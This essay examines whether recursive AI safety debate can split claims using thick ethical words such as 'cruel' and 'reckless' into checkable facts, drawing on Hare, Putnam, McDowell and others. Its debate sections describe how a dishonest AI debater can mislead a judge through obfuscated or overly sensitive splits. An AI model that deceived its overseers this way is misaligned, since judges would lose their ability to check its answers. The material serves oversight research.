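# Thick ethical concepts and the limits of splitting AI debates into facts and values

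## How a recursive debate splits a question, and what it needs from words

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know or can do more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system that wins. In recursive debate, the debaters keep breaking a hard question into smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can check. Many questions worth debating this way contain words like "cruel", "reckless", "fair" and "safe", which describe a thing and evaluate it at once. Philosophers call the ideas behind these words thick ethical concepts, and they disagree about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. Anyone who hopes to break "the guard was cruel" into plain matters of fact is assuming that it can.

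### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They start from the ways people can teach a machine. A person can label images and let the machine imitate the labels. Hardly anyone could control an unfamiliar robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it has done one, so the machine can learn from people's approval instead of a demonstration. With harder tasks, such as writing a proof thousands of pages long, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after seeing it, so training on human approval rewards whatever looks right.

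One possible solution comes from the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays out the rest of the game against the first, the novice only has to count the score at the end.

Debate applies this to questions in general. Both agents see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, but neither agent has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as a matter for experiment.

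"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither lists the beaches, the February weather or the merits of Hawaii. If Alice switches to Hawaii during the debate, she loses because she has abandoned Alaska.

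The full case for any destination is a tree containing every point, every reply to it, and every reply to the reply. The judge sees only one path through that tree, but the path is evidence about the rest because the debaters chose their moves to win. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so if her best objection fails, the ones she passed over would probably have failed too. This inference is weaker when the debaters are less skilled. An amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play once, but very little about the best opening move from a single game between beginners.

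### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues also give a case where the inference is exact. Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to some large limit. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to check them all.

Suppose Alice claims that seven of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. There are actually six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half, and her two figures must add up to her total. The true figures are four below 8 and two from 8 upwards, which make six, so she has to falsify at least one of them. She says four and three. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice must now split 8–15. There is one prime in 8–11 and one in 12–15, but she says one and two. Bob points to 12–15. She says one for 12–13 and one for 14–15. Bob points to 14–15, and Alice has to name a prime there. She picks 15. The judge notices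 that 15 is three times five, so Alice loses.

The judge did some addition and tested one number out of sixteen. Each doubling of the range adds one step, so a debate about the first billion numbers takes about thirty steps. If Alice had said six at the start, she could have told the truth at every split, and Bob would have had no winning move.

This works because a total is the sum of its halves. If a claimed total is false, at least one of the claimed halves must be false too, so Bob can follow the error down to a single number. The example also depends on the word "prime" having the same meaning at every level, and on the judge being able to apply it without consulting anyone's opinion.

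### The tree and the combining rule

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the general form. A debater splits a claim x into q subclaims, y₁ to y_q, and gives each a yes-or-no answer, z₁ to z_q. A combining rule M takes those answers and returns an answer for x. It has to meet one condition. Write L(x) for the correct answer to x; then

M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i.

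The rule for combining answers must turn correct answers to the subclaims into a correct answer to the claim above them. The parties agree on this rule before the debate begins, while the debaters invent the subclaims as they go. Each subclaim may split into q more, through d levels. The claims at the bottom, which nobody splits further, are called leaves. One question to a trusted source settles each leaf, and in a real debate that source is human judgement.

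A tree of width q and depth d has q^d leaves. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the tree is four levels deep, it has 10^4 = 10,000 leaves, and a judge who spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours. A single path through the same tree passes through four splits and ends at one leaf.

How much one path reveals depends on the rule for combining subclaims. The simplest rule is AND, under which the claim is true if every subclaim is. A single false subclaim overturns the whole, so a dishonest Alice needs to hide only one. Li and colleagues compare this with majority vote. Suppose the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do, but most do not, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, and Bob has about one chance in four of hitting one by picking at random. If she says that exactly 50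 do, only one of her claims need be false, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Their protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a known way to cheat. Alice asserts that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She splits the possible divisors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, and so that some range contains a divisor, but to find it Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method does in reasonable time. The judge learns nothing from the path the debate takes, because Bob cannot steer it to the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the game so that Bob assigns probabilities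 to the subclaims instead of looking for the false one, but an honest Alice can then count on winning only with arguments that survive small changes in those probabilities.

Experiments with people and language models are still far from the recursive debate described in theory. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological developments, with 507 human participants across its experiments. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing a single AI adviser did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance. The judges read a whole short debate rather than one leaf of a tree, and every question had a true answer and a false one. *AI Debaters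 are More Persuasive* (2025) notes that most debate experiments have used questions with an established right answer, then examines subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have an answer key.

Irving and colleagues noted early on that a reader could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They called for experiments on value judgements, including fairness. They also worried that human reasoning constantly uses concepts that nobody can formalise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) leaves value judgements out of scope.

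### Thick words, thin words and Hume's gap

Some words only describe, such as "square", "wombat" and "unequal in income". Others, which philosophers call thin terms, evaluate and describe little or nothing: "good", "bad", "right", "wrong", "ought". Thick terms both evaluate and describe. Someone who hears that Max did a bad thing learns almost nothing about what he did. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, a speaker who calls Jane courageous expresses approval of her and also describes her as willing to face risk. A thick concept is the idea that a thick term expresses. The label comes from Bernard Williams, who in 1985 described such concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether they apply depends on how things are, and when they do apply there is often a reason to act.

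The line between descriptive and evaluative words is not sharp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a neutral definition of "descriptive" may be little more than a long list of words that most people would put on the "is" side of the is/ought line, and it may be vague whether "honest" belongs on the list.

The extension of a term is everything it correctly applies to. Among the numbers below 16, the extension of "prime" is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the six numbers that Alice miscounted. The extension of "cruel" is all cruel acts and people.

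The Internet Encyclopedia's entry separates a strong version of the fact–value distinction from a weak one. On the strong version, evaluations cannot be factual, because they express attitudes or give instructions, and an instruction is neither true nor false. The weak version only sorts words into two classes and leaves open whether an evaluation can also state a fact.

David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that an "ought" cannot be inferred from "is" alone. Suppose that a guard gave a prisoner no water for two days, that the guard had plenty, and that the prisoner was in pain. No list of such facts, however long, entails that the guard ought to have acted differently. That conclusion needs a premise containing "ought" or "bad", for instance that it is bad to let a person suffer when one could easily prevent it. The gap would remain even if there were moral facts,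 because it is between descriptive and evaluative statements, and a conclusion cannot contain an evaluation that is in none of its premises.

### Three tests for a split

Hume's point seems to be a problem for a debate whose leaves are all empirical, but it also suggests a solution. If the evaluation must enter through a premise, the debaters can state that premise openly and leave the rest to evidence. For the claim "the guard was cruel", the empirical leaves might be that the prisoner suffered from thirst, that the guard knew it, and that the guard could easily have brought water. The combining rule is AND. The value premise, stated separately, is that it is bad to knowingly let someone suffer when one could easily prevent it. If the debaters disagree about whether the guard knew, the judge can check the cell log, and even a judge who thinks prisoners deserve whatever they get can read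 it as well as anyone. No log can settle the value premise, which the parties have to accept at the outset, as they accept the combining rule, or argue about separately.

If every thick claim could be split this way, a debate could handle claims about cruelty much as it handles claims about primes. Three tests determine whether a given split has succeeded.

A word passes the matching test if its descriptive part picks out the same things as the word itself. The combining rule has to meet the same condition. If the leaves can all be true of an act that is not cruel, correct answers to them will give a wrong answer to the question they were split from, and the honest debater can lose even though no leaf is false. The leaves about the guard, put in general terms, fail in both directions. They include a parent who lets a child sulk over a refused sweet, and they exclude a torturer who could stop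 only at great personal sacrifice. A better description may fix both cases, but some philosophers, most prominently John McDowell, have argued that no purely descriptive account can match such a word.

A description passes the outsider test if a judge who does not share the values behind the word could apply it, including to new cases. Suppose a debater repairs the leaves by writing that the act "caused more suffering than the occasion warranted". This wording handles both the parent and the torturer, and it may well match "cruel" closely. But the judge now has to decide how much suffering an occasion warrants. Two honest judges with different values would give different answers to the same leaf, so the tree would no longer rest on a single trusted source.

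A value premise passes the restatement test if someone can state it without using the word again. "Cruelty is bad" is hard to dispute but doesn't help here, because the judge can't apply it without already knowing which acts are cruel, which was the original question. The premise has to say what is bad in other terms, and this is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Margaret Little's observation that people struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of "cruel".

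## Whether cruel has a purely descriptive equivalent

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether prolonged solitary confinement is cruel, and Alice says it is. Hoping to keep values out of the argument, she offers three leaves about one prison. Its isolated prisoners spend at least 22 hours a day alone in a cell, for more than fifteen days in a row. Their scores on a distress questionnaire rise by at least ten points. The prison isolates them to punish them, not to protect anyone. The combining rule is AND. The judge can check the first leaf in the cell logs, the second in a psychologist's records and the third in the warden's orders, provided the warden wrote down his real reasons.

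A descriptive equivalent of "cruel" would be a description in purely non-evaluative words that has the same extension. These leaves would give Alice one, at least for prisons, if they passed the matching test, but they soon fail it. A man who has spent ten years alone may be no more distressed this month than last, because he has stopped wanting company. The second leaf is false of him, yet many people would call his the cruellest case in the building. Another prisoner has received threats, and the warden isolates him because that is less trouble than moving him to another wing. The purpose is protection, so the third leaf is false, but the confinement may still be cruel. Alice can add clauses for both men, but philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone could ever finish adding them.

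### Hare's two-part account

R. M. Hare, in *The language of morals* (1952), gave an account on which she could. Hare was a non-cognitivist, which means that he took moral judgements to be closer to instructions than to statements of fact. He found two kinds of meaning in value words. Their descriptive meaning conveys information about a thing, and their prescriptive meaning commends or condemns it. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* reduces the view, which it attributes to Hare and to Charles Stevenson, to a rough formula. Applied to "cruel", it reads:

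"This act is cruel" means "This act has descriptive qualities A, B and C, and I disapprove of it because of them."

Separabilists hold that a thick concept consists of distinct descriptive and evaluative parts. Hare was one, and he also held that the descriptive part alone settles which acts the word covers, which many separabilists deny. If he was right, Alice's task is to find A, B and C and use them as her leaves. A judge who disapproves of nothing that happens in prisons can then check them as well as anyone else.

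Hare's evidence included a story from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. A boy in a classroom spits in another boy's face, and the second boy quietly hits him. The teacher tells the second boy that this was rude. The second boy later says to the first, with a grin, that he will grant it was rude. Hare concluded that someone can accept that an act meets the descriptive conditions for "rude" without condemning it.

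Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, gives the boy a different thought: there is something wrong with rudeness, but the other boy had it coming. On this reading, he still counts the rudeness against his act but thinks something else outweighs it. Putnam points out that it is worth saying that rudeness is sometimes right, whereas nobody would bother to say that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant. He also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who objects that Hare ties evaluation too closely to motivation, since a bored or despairing person can judge something good without desiring it. So the grin doesn't show that "rude" has a neutral use, although it doesn't rule one out either.

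### Surgery without anaesthetic, and a ruined talent

Putnam's main example is "cruel". Someone who is asked what sort of person a child's teacher is, and answers that he is very cruel, has already criticised him both as a teacher and as a man. The speaker can't then call him a good man without further explanation. A historian, though, may write that a monarch was exceptionally cruel, or that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions, and mean it as a plain report. The same word can be used both to evaluate and to describe. Putnam calls this entanglement, meaning that fact and value cannot be fully separated in much of our language, including the language of science.

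Hare would say that the historian is using the descriptive part of "cruel" and leaving out the disapproval. In a passage that Putnam quotes, Hare observes that we can say of a victim "He was caused to suffer deeply" and add that there was nothing wrong in it. This suggests that the descriptive part is "causing deep suffering". Putnam gives a counterexample in each direction. Before anaesthesia, every operation caused great pain, but surgeons were not normally being cruel. Conversely, someone might deliberately lead a young person into debauchery to stop them from fulfilling a great talent. This could be extremely cruel even if the victim never felt any obvious pain.

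He adds that "causing deep suffering" is not a neutral phrase, because "suffering" means more than pain and "deep" means more than "a lot". In the talent case, Hare could reply that the ruined musician does suffer deeply, without noticing it. That would save the definition only by counting a wasted life as suffering, and a judge would then have to decide what wastes a life before checking the leaf claim.

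Alice could try to repair the definition. She could exclude the surgeon by writing "causes pain, except as a means to healing", but that still counts a fair punishment or a hard training session as cruel. If she widens the exception to "except as a means to something worth the pain", the definition fails the outsider test, just as "more suffering than the occasion warranted" did. She could include the corrupter by adding "or prevents a person from developing an ability", but then parents who cannot afford violin lessons count as cruel. If she limits this clause to people who act out of spite, she has used another thick word. The philosopher John Mackie wrote more narrowly of cruelty as causing pain "just for fun". That description excludes the surgeon, but also the guard who leaves a prisoner thirsty out of indifference and most officials who run isolation wings.

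These cases refute some short definitions. Putnam makes the stronger claim that nobody can say what the descriptive meaning of "cruel" is without using the word or a synonym. Two counterexamples cannot establish that, because a longer definition might accommodate both. He relies on an argument from John McDowell to support the general claim.

### McDowell's outsider

McDowell published the argument in 1981. He aimed it at non-cognitivists, and he meant it to cover value words in general. For "cruel" it has two premises and a conclusion:

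1. If "cruel" had a descriptive equivalent, a person could master the use of the word without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody could master the use of the word without understanding its evaluative point.
3. So "cruel" has no descriptive equivalent.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, McDowell seems to use "mastery" to mean the ability to apply the word correctly to new cases and to recognise one's own mistakes with it, so memorising a list of acts that others have called cruel is not enough.

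According to the first premise, a descriptive equivalent of "cruel" would be a neutral description that fits all cruel acts and no others. Anyone who knew the description could use it to tell which acts are cruel, whether or not they saw anything bad in those acts.

The second premise is harder to assess. It concerns an outsider, someone who does not share the outlook behind a word and cannot enter into it even in imagination. A judge who sees nothing bad in anyone's suffering, and cannot imagine minding it, would have to learn "cruel" from a list of examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* cites examples from Margaret Little that could start the list. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who performs a painful spinal tap is not cruel.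 The list could also include two more acts that are not cruel, an amputation before anaesthesia was available and refusing a child a sweet to protect her teeth.

The outsider notices that all six cases fit "causes pain and brings no medical benefit". Then she meets a chess player whose defeated opponent bursts into tears. The winner fits her description of cruelty, but people tell her he isn't cruel, so she adds an exception for games that both sides agreed to play. She then meets a grandmaster who could checkmate a nervous child in two moves but instead spends an hour taking the child's pieces one by one while his friends laugh. People call him cruel, even though her new exception covers him. Someone who knows what is bad about cruelty judges both chess cases correctly at once, without a rule about chess.

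Exercises like this make the second premise plausible, but they don't prove it. The outsider has failed with two descriptions, but a third might work. Hare thought she could succeed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that an outsider could observe how new cases resemble old ones and infer from this whether the word applies. He also thought any thick term could have a neutral counterpart, because a speaker can use the word for the same things without the evaluation by saying it in a certain tone of voice or putting it in scare quotes.

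The obvious objection is that nobody can understand "cruel" in scare quotes without already understanding the word itself. The Internet Encyclopedia's entry notes that someone might in principle learn the neutral concept another way, without ever meeting the people who use the evaluative one. That may be enough for Hare, who only needs the concept to be possible, but it doesn't help Alice. She has to write the leaf down, and if she writes "the confinement was 'cruel'", the judge has nothing to look up in the logs.

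McDowell's outsider is also more extreme than the judge in the outsider test, who need only reject the values behind a word. Putnam says that skilled use of "cruel" requires an ability to identify with the relevant point of view "at least in imagination". A judge who thinks prisoners deserve whatever they get may fully have this ability and may know what other people would call cruel. McDowell's argument does not show that she would misapply the word. Bernard Williams's discussion of outsiders, which focuses on words like "lewd", is more relevant to her.

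McDowell's argument applies to separabilists only if they hold, as Hare did, that the descriptive part of a concept fixes its extension by itself. If the evaluative part helps to determine which acts are cruel, a person who grasps only the descriptive part will apply the word wrongly, so the theory predicts the outsider's failure. Separabilists who analyse "reckless" or "selfish" in this way can accept McDowell's conclusion and keep the two parts. The Internet Encyclopedia adds that the argument also applies to some inseparabilists. Inseparabilists hold that a thick concept is both descriptive and evaluative without consisting of two such parts, but they can still consistently believe that a neutral description happens to cover the same acts. Those who do are as open to McDowell's argument as Hare is.

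### Shapelessness

A descriptive equivalent might exist without being part of what "cruel" means. Water is H₂O, but nobody discovered this by reflecting on the word "water". In the same way, research might reveal some measurable property that all cruel acts have and no other acts do. An outsider who knew about this property could identify cruel acts by measuring it. If McDowell's second premise is true, there can be no such property, discovered or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws this stronger thesis from his argument. Philosophers call it shapelessness, the claim that the things a value word covers have no non-evaluative pattern in common.

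In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen distinguishes shapelessness, the claim that cruel acts share no descriptive pattern, from the weaker claim that no such pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel". A debater could accept the weaker claim and still use any pattern that scientists find, but if shapelessness is true, there is none to find.

McDowell argued only that it is possible for cruel acts to lack any pattern that a person could see without the idea of cruelty. Most philosophers accept that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, meaning that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. If one isolation wing is cruel and another isn't, there must be some other difference between them, perhaps in the length of the stay or in what the staff know. Supervenience doesn't guarantee such a pattern, because a list of all possible cruel acts,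 each described in full, could be endless without having one.

Simon Kirchin's chocolate example suggests how such a list might go on. Refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it can be cruel, but it can be kind if the reason is that her teeth may rot. If someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, sharing the chocolate may be kinder despite her teeth. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and no fact is obviously the last. Kirchin concludes only that, for all we know, the evaluative has no non-evaluative shape. Väyrynen answers that, for all he knows, it has one. Debbie Roberts, who also defends shapelessness, argues that it explains why the outsider fails. That gives a reason to believe in shapelessness only to people who already agree that the outsider fails, which Hare did not.

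Väyrynen's own objection is that the same difficulty arises with words that have nothing to do with value. Saying what all painful experiences have in common, without using "painful" or relying on an understanding of it, looks as hopeless as Little's task, yet "painful" is not an evaluative word. "Horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define too. The difficulty of defining "cruel" therefore shows at most that cruelty does not reduce to anything else, and it remains open whether the word is hard to define because it is evaluative.

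Putnam recalls that the logical positivist Rudolf Carnap at first required every factual term to be observable or reducible to observation. By 1938 Carnap had conceded that physics uses "electron" and "charge" without any such definition. These terms are justified because theories that contain them predict experience better. If physicists can state facts with irreducible terms, then the lack of a neutral definition does not prove that "cruel" cannot be used to state facts.

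This matters to Alice because it affects what she could do without a descriptive equivalent for "cruel". If "cruel" is like "painful", she could stop looking for simpler leaves and use the word itself in one, and judges with different values might all give the same answer, as they would if asked whether a burn is painful. If "cruel" resists definition because people with different values sort cases differently, using it in a leaf leaves the judge to settle the dispute. Väyrynen's argument shows that failed definitions can't establish which explanation is right, but it doesn't establish that itself. To find out, one would have to check whether judges who disagree about punishment also disagree about which prisons are cruel when they have the same facts.

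### Learning from examples

People learn the word "cruel" from a modest number of examples. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) bases an objection to shapelessness on facts of this kind. It is aimed at particularists, who deny that sound moral judgement depends on a supply of moral principles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*). Many particularists also accept shapelessness.

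Jackson, Pettit and Smith start with how descriptive information changes our verdicts. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we think the act wrong. If we then learn that breaking it saved a life, we change our minds, and if we learn that many more lives were lost as a result, we think it wrong again. Kirchin's chocolate example has the same structure, but he takes it as a sign that no description will ever be complete. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think our verdicts follow the descriptive facts so closely that they must be responding to something in those facts.

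The learnability objection is that people could not learn to use "cruel" as they do if shapelessness were true, that is, if cruel acts had nothing descriptive in common. A child hears a few dozen acts called cruel and then applies the word to acts unlike any of them, mostly in agreement with other people. Nobody could do this from examples that followed no pattern, so cruel acts must share a descriptive pattern, though it may be far too complicated for anyone to state.

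Particularists can reply that the child does learn a pattern, but an evaluative one. A parent who says "don't, that's cruel" is teaching the child to notice and mind what the dog feels. The child can then see what kicking a dog has in common with leaving someone off a guest list. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also charge that shapelessness violates the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers what he calls a limited defence of particularism against this charge. A particularist can at least say that every cruel act is cruel because of its descriptive features, while denying that those features are the same each time.

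The reply explains how a person could learn the word if caring what happens to the dog is a way of detecting something, but it leaves open how the detecting works. Whatever the child comes to see, the information that reaches her eyes and ears is about dogs, boots and yelps. Her finite brain turns that information into verdicts that agree with other people's. A follower of Jackson, Pettit and Smith will say that her brain has found the descriptive pattern, while the particularist will say that it has found cruelty, and that cruel acts share no pattern that can be described in terms of boots and yelps.

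McDowell's more general answer draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, which Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* examines in detail. McDowell holds that even when a pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, we cannot grasp what counts as going on in the same way apart from the inclinations the pupil acquired in training. If so, arithmetic rests on a shared practice just as talk of cruelty does. But this also limits the damage to debate, because relying on a practice causes trouble only when people go on differently, as they might with "cruel". The judge could safely rely on one to check whether 15 was prime, since everyone trained in arithmetic goes on in the same way.

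### A model that predicts the word

A language model trained on human text is the kind of learner this dispute is about, and researchers can inspect it in ways they can't inspect a child. Suppose a model reads neutral descriptions of ten thousand new acts and agrees with a panel of people on whether the act is cruel in 98% of cases. Would that count against McDowell?

It would be weak evidence against McDowell's second premise, because the model is a poor stand-in for an outsider. Its training text is full of people condemning cruelty, excusing it and begging others to stop. Whether or not the model understands any of this, it could have learned the connection between the word and what people object to. A fairer test would train a model without evaluative language, using only neutral descriptions of acts, each labelled "cruel" or "not cruel". The labels would still come from people who understand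 cruelty. But if that model got the chess cases right, having seen nothing like them, McDowell's followers would have to say either that it had acquired an evaluative outlook from the labels alone or that an outsider can master the word after all.

The model's success would not straightforwardly refute shapelessness. In one sense the model would be a descriptive equivalent, since it takes neutral descriptions and returns the right verdicts, and someone could print its weights as a very long formula. But according to the shapelessness thesis, cruel acts share no similarity that is intelligible without the idea of cruelty, and nobody could understand a formula made of billions of numbers. Jackson, Pettit and Smith never promised a pattern that people could state, so they could cite the formula as support for their view. The two camps would then disagree about what counts as a pattern, and higher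 accuracy would not settle that.

In a debate, predicting from examples what is cruel differs importantly from giving a description that a judge can check. Alice could add a leaf that reads "the model classifies this prison's regime as cruel". This claim is empirical, and the judge can verify it by running the model. But the model predicts what people call cruel, and people can be wrong. Väyrynen points out that competent speakers in general can know what a word means and still be mistaken about what it applies to. A model trained on the writings of a society that flogged its children would classify few floggings as cruel. To conclude from the model's output that the prison's regime is cruel, the judge has to trust the people who supplied the examples.

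She also cannot trace an error the way Bob traced the miscounted primes. If the model is wrong about the prison, the mistake is somewhere in its weights or its training data, and neither can be broken down into smaller claims about prisons that Bob could challenge one at a time. The model's output is expert testimony, which may be good evidence, but it doesn't let a judge see for herself that the word applies, as a descriptive equivalent was supposed to do.

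### The value judgement in the combining rule

Suppose Alice and Bob use only empirical leaves and every answer is correct. The judge still needs a rule that turns the answers into "cruel" or "not cruel". Three yes-or-no leaves have 2³ = 8 possible combinations of answers. A rule gives a verdict for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, of which AND is only one.

Two judges might consider the four combinations in which the first leaf is true. One thinks that only safety can justify isolating a person. The other thinks that isolation is cruel when it causes undeserved distress, and is satisfied that this prison punishes only the guilty.

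| Distress rises? | Purpose | Verdict of the judge who cares about safety | Verdict of the judge who cares about desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Punishment | Cruel | Not cruel |
| Yes | Protection | Not cruel | Cruel |
| No | Punishment | Cruel | Not cruel |
| No | Protection | Not cruel | Not cruel |

They could accept the same findings of fact about the prison and still disagree in three of the four rows, because they hold different views about what makes confinement cruel. In this debate, those views take the form of different combining rules.

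The protocol that Li and colleagues describe assumes that the rule is agreed in advance. This is no problem with primes, because anyone who can add will accept the rule. With "cruel", agreeing on the rule means agreeing which facts make confinement cruel, which is most of what Alice and Bob wanted to debate. If fact and value are entangled in "cruel", as Putnam says, then removing the value from the leaves moves it into the rule, where it can't be challenged by examining a leaf. Some of the value also remains in the numbers. The log can show that a prisoner spent sixteen days alone, and the records can show that his score rose by eleven points, but somebody chose fifteen days and ten points as the thresholds, and that choice did not come from the log or the questionnaire.

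McDowell's argument still allows a correct rule. A single claim about one prison has only one set of correct answers to the leaves, and the rule only has to return the right verdict for that set. If supervenience holds, enough facts about the prison will always determine the verdict. Alice therefore only needs the judge to accept that these facts amount to cruelty in this prison, and doesn't have to find a pattern shared by dogs, parties and isolation wings. But if McDowell is right, the judge cannot recognise the cruelty from descriptive knowledge alone, because recognising it requires the concept of cruelty, which the leaves were meant to replace.

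Alice can state the rule as a subclaim that a prison's regime is cruel if it isolates people for more than fifteen days as a punishment and their distress rises by ten points. That is better than leaving the rule unstated, because Bob can now attack it. But the subclaim contains the word "cruel". If she splits it into empirical leaves, she needs another rule to combine them, and Bob can ask why anyone should accept that one. Eventually she has to stop at a claim that contains a value word and give it to a judge who understands the word.

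Bob would naturally attack such a claim with a counterexample. If someone says that confinement is cruel only if distress rises, he can point to the man who has stopped wanting company. Nobody disputes the logs or the questionnaire, but the judge still has to see for herself what is wrong with leaving him in confinement.

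## Whether reckless can be analysed with a value judgement inside it

A small ferry is rated safe in waves of up to two metres. One evening the waves are three metres high, and the captain sails anyway to keep to the timetable. He has two deckhands and one passenger aboard. A month later he sails again in the same conditions, with the same number of people. This time the passenger has a burst appendix, the island has no surgeon and the rescue helicopter can't fly. On both evenings the captain knows there is a 1% chance of losing the boat and everyone on it. Most people would call the first trip reckless but not the second.

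Any description of the boat, the waves and the captain's knowledge would fit both trips, so none can match "reckless". The trips differ in purpose, which is also a matter of fact, so Alice might add a leaf saying that the captain sailed to keep to the timetable. But another captain might sail to win a bet, and another because he wants his dinner. Alice would have to list every purpose that fails to justify the risk, and that failure is the only thing they obviously have in common.

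Some separabilists put that judgement inside the analysis, which lets them accept McDowell's point about outsiders.

### Bad because of this particular risk

The simplest separabilist formula is "x is D, and therefore x is E", where D is a description and E an evaluation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes the thick term cover everything D covers, which exposes the formula to McDowell's argument. In 1992 Stephan Burton proposed changing it slightly, to "x is E in virtue of some particular instance of D". On his analysis, "courageous" means good, at least in one respect, in virtue of some particular instance of "sticking to one's guns despite great personal risk".

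On the same model, "reckless" might mean bad because of a particular instance of knowingly endangering people. Both ferry trips endanger people, but only the timetable trip is bad because of it. An outsider who can recognise danger would pick out both trips but not know which to call reckless, as McDowell would expect. The facts that make the difference, such as the appendix and the grounded helicopter, are details of the particular trip, not part of what the word means.

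The word "bad" is a problem for the formula. If it means bad in one respect, the rescue seems to count as reckless too, since the danger to the deckhands is a drawback the captain would avoid if he could. If it means bad on the whole, the rescue doesn't count as reckless, but then nobody could consistently say that a general's gamble was reckless and still the right thing to do.

It is also unclear which facts about an instance count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what limits the choice of relevant facts, and whether anyone could identify them without already understanding the thick term. Suppose the captain sails into the same waves to terrify a passenger he dislikes. The trip is bad because of this instance of endangering people, so it counts as reckless under the formula, but "malicious" seems a better word for what is wrong with it. Someone who knows what "reckless" means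 can tell that the formula was meant to capture a different sort of badness, but if no one else can, the analysis is circular.

Burton also held that no narrower description could repair the formula, even in principle, because some instances of any description, however precise, would be bad and others not. This would be a serious problem for a debate, since settling the verdict on one ferry would never supply a rule for judging the next.

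### A worthwhile goal as part of courage

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that McDowell's argument defeats Hare's two-part account, and they add the missing value judgement to the analysis. On their account, to call an act "courageous" is to say that it is good, that it involves accepting harm or the risk of harm for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, and that any act with this property is good because of it.

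The analysis of "courageous" contains two value judgements. The overall evaluation is that the act is good. The embedded evaluation is that the goods outweigh the harm, and we have to settle this before we can tell whether the act was courageous. Elstein and Hurka compare the Spartans at Thermopylae, who died to preserve Greek civilisation, with someone who refuses a robber's demand for "A nickel or your life". Both accept a risk of death, but the Spartans were courageous and the other person is foolhardy, because a nickel isn't worth dying for.

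An analysis of "reckless" on this pattern would be:

"This act is reckless" means "This act is bad, the person doing it knowingly exposes people to a risk of harm for goods too small to justify that risk, and any act with this property is bad because of it."

This analysis separates the two ferry trips without listing purposes. It also explains why people who agree on every fact can disagree about whether the word applies. Elstein and Hurka imagine a woman who sacrifices her career to make a purely symbolic protest against something her company did. People who think symbolic acts have value in themselves may call her courageous, and people who care only about results will call her foolhardy. Similarly, suppose the ferry captain crosses in three-metre waves to bring a priest to a dying man whom no doctor can save. Someone who believes that the last rites affect what happens to the man's soul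 will weigh the trip very differently from someone who thinks they bring him only an hour's comfort.

The same device answers Putnam's objections about cruelty. Elstein and Hurka suggest that cruelty involves causing some evil, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeon working without anaesthetic is not cruel, because he neither wants the patient's pain nor is indifferent to it. The person who ruins a young talent is cruel if wasting a talent is an evil, which a judge would have to decide. Hare needed to avoid that decision, but on this analysis applying the word "cruel" requires it.

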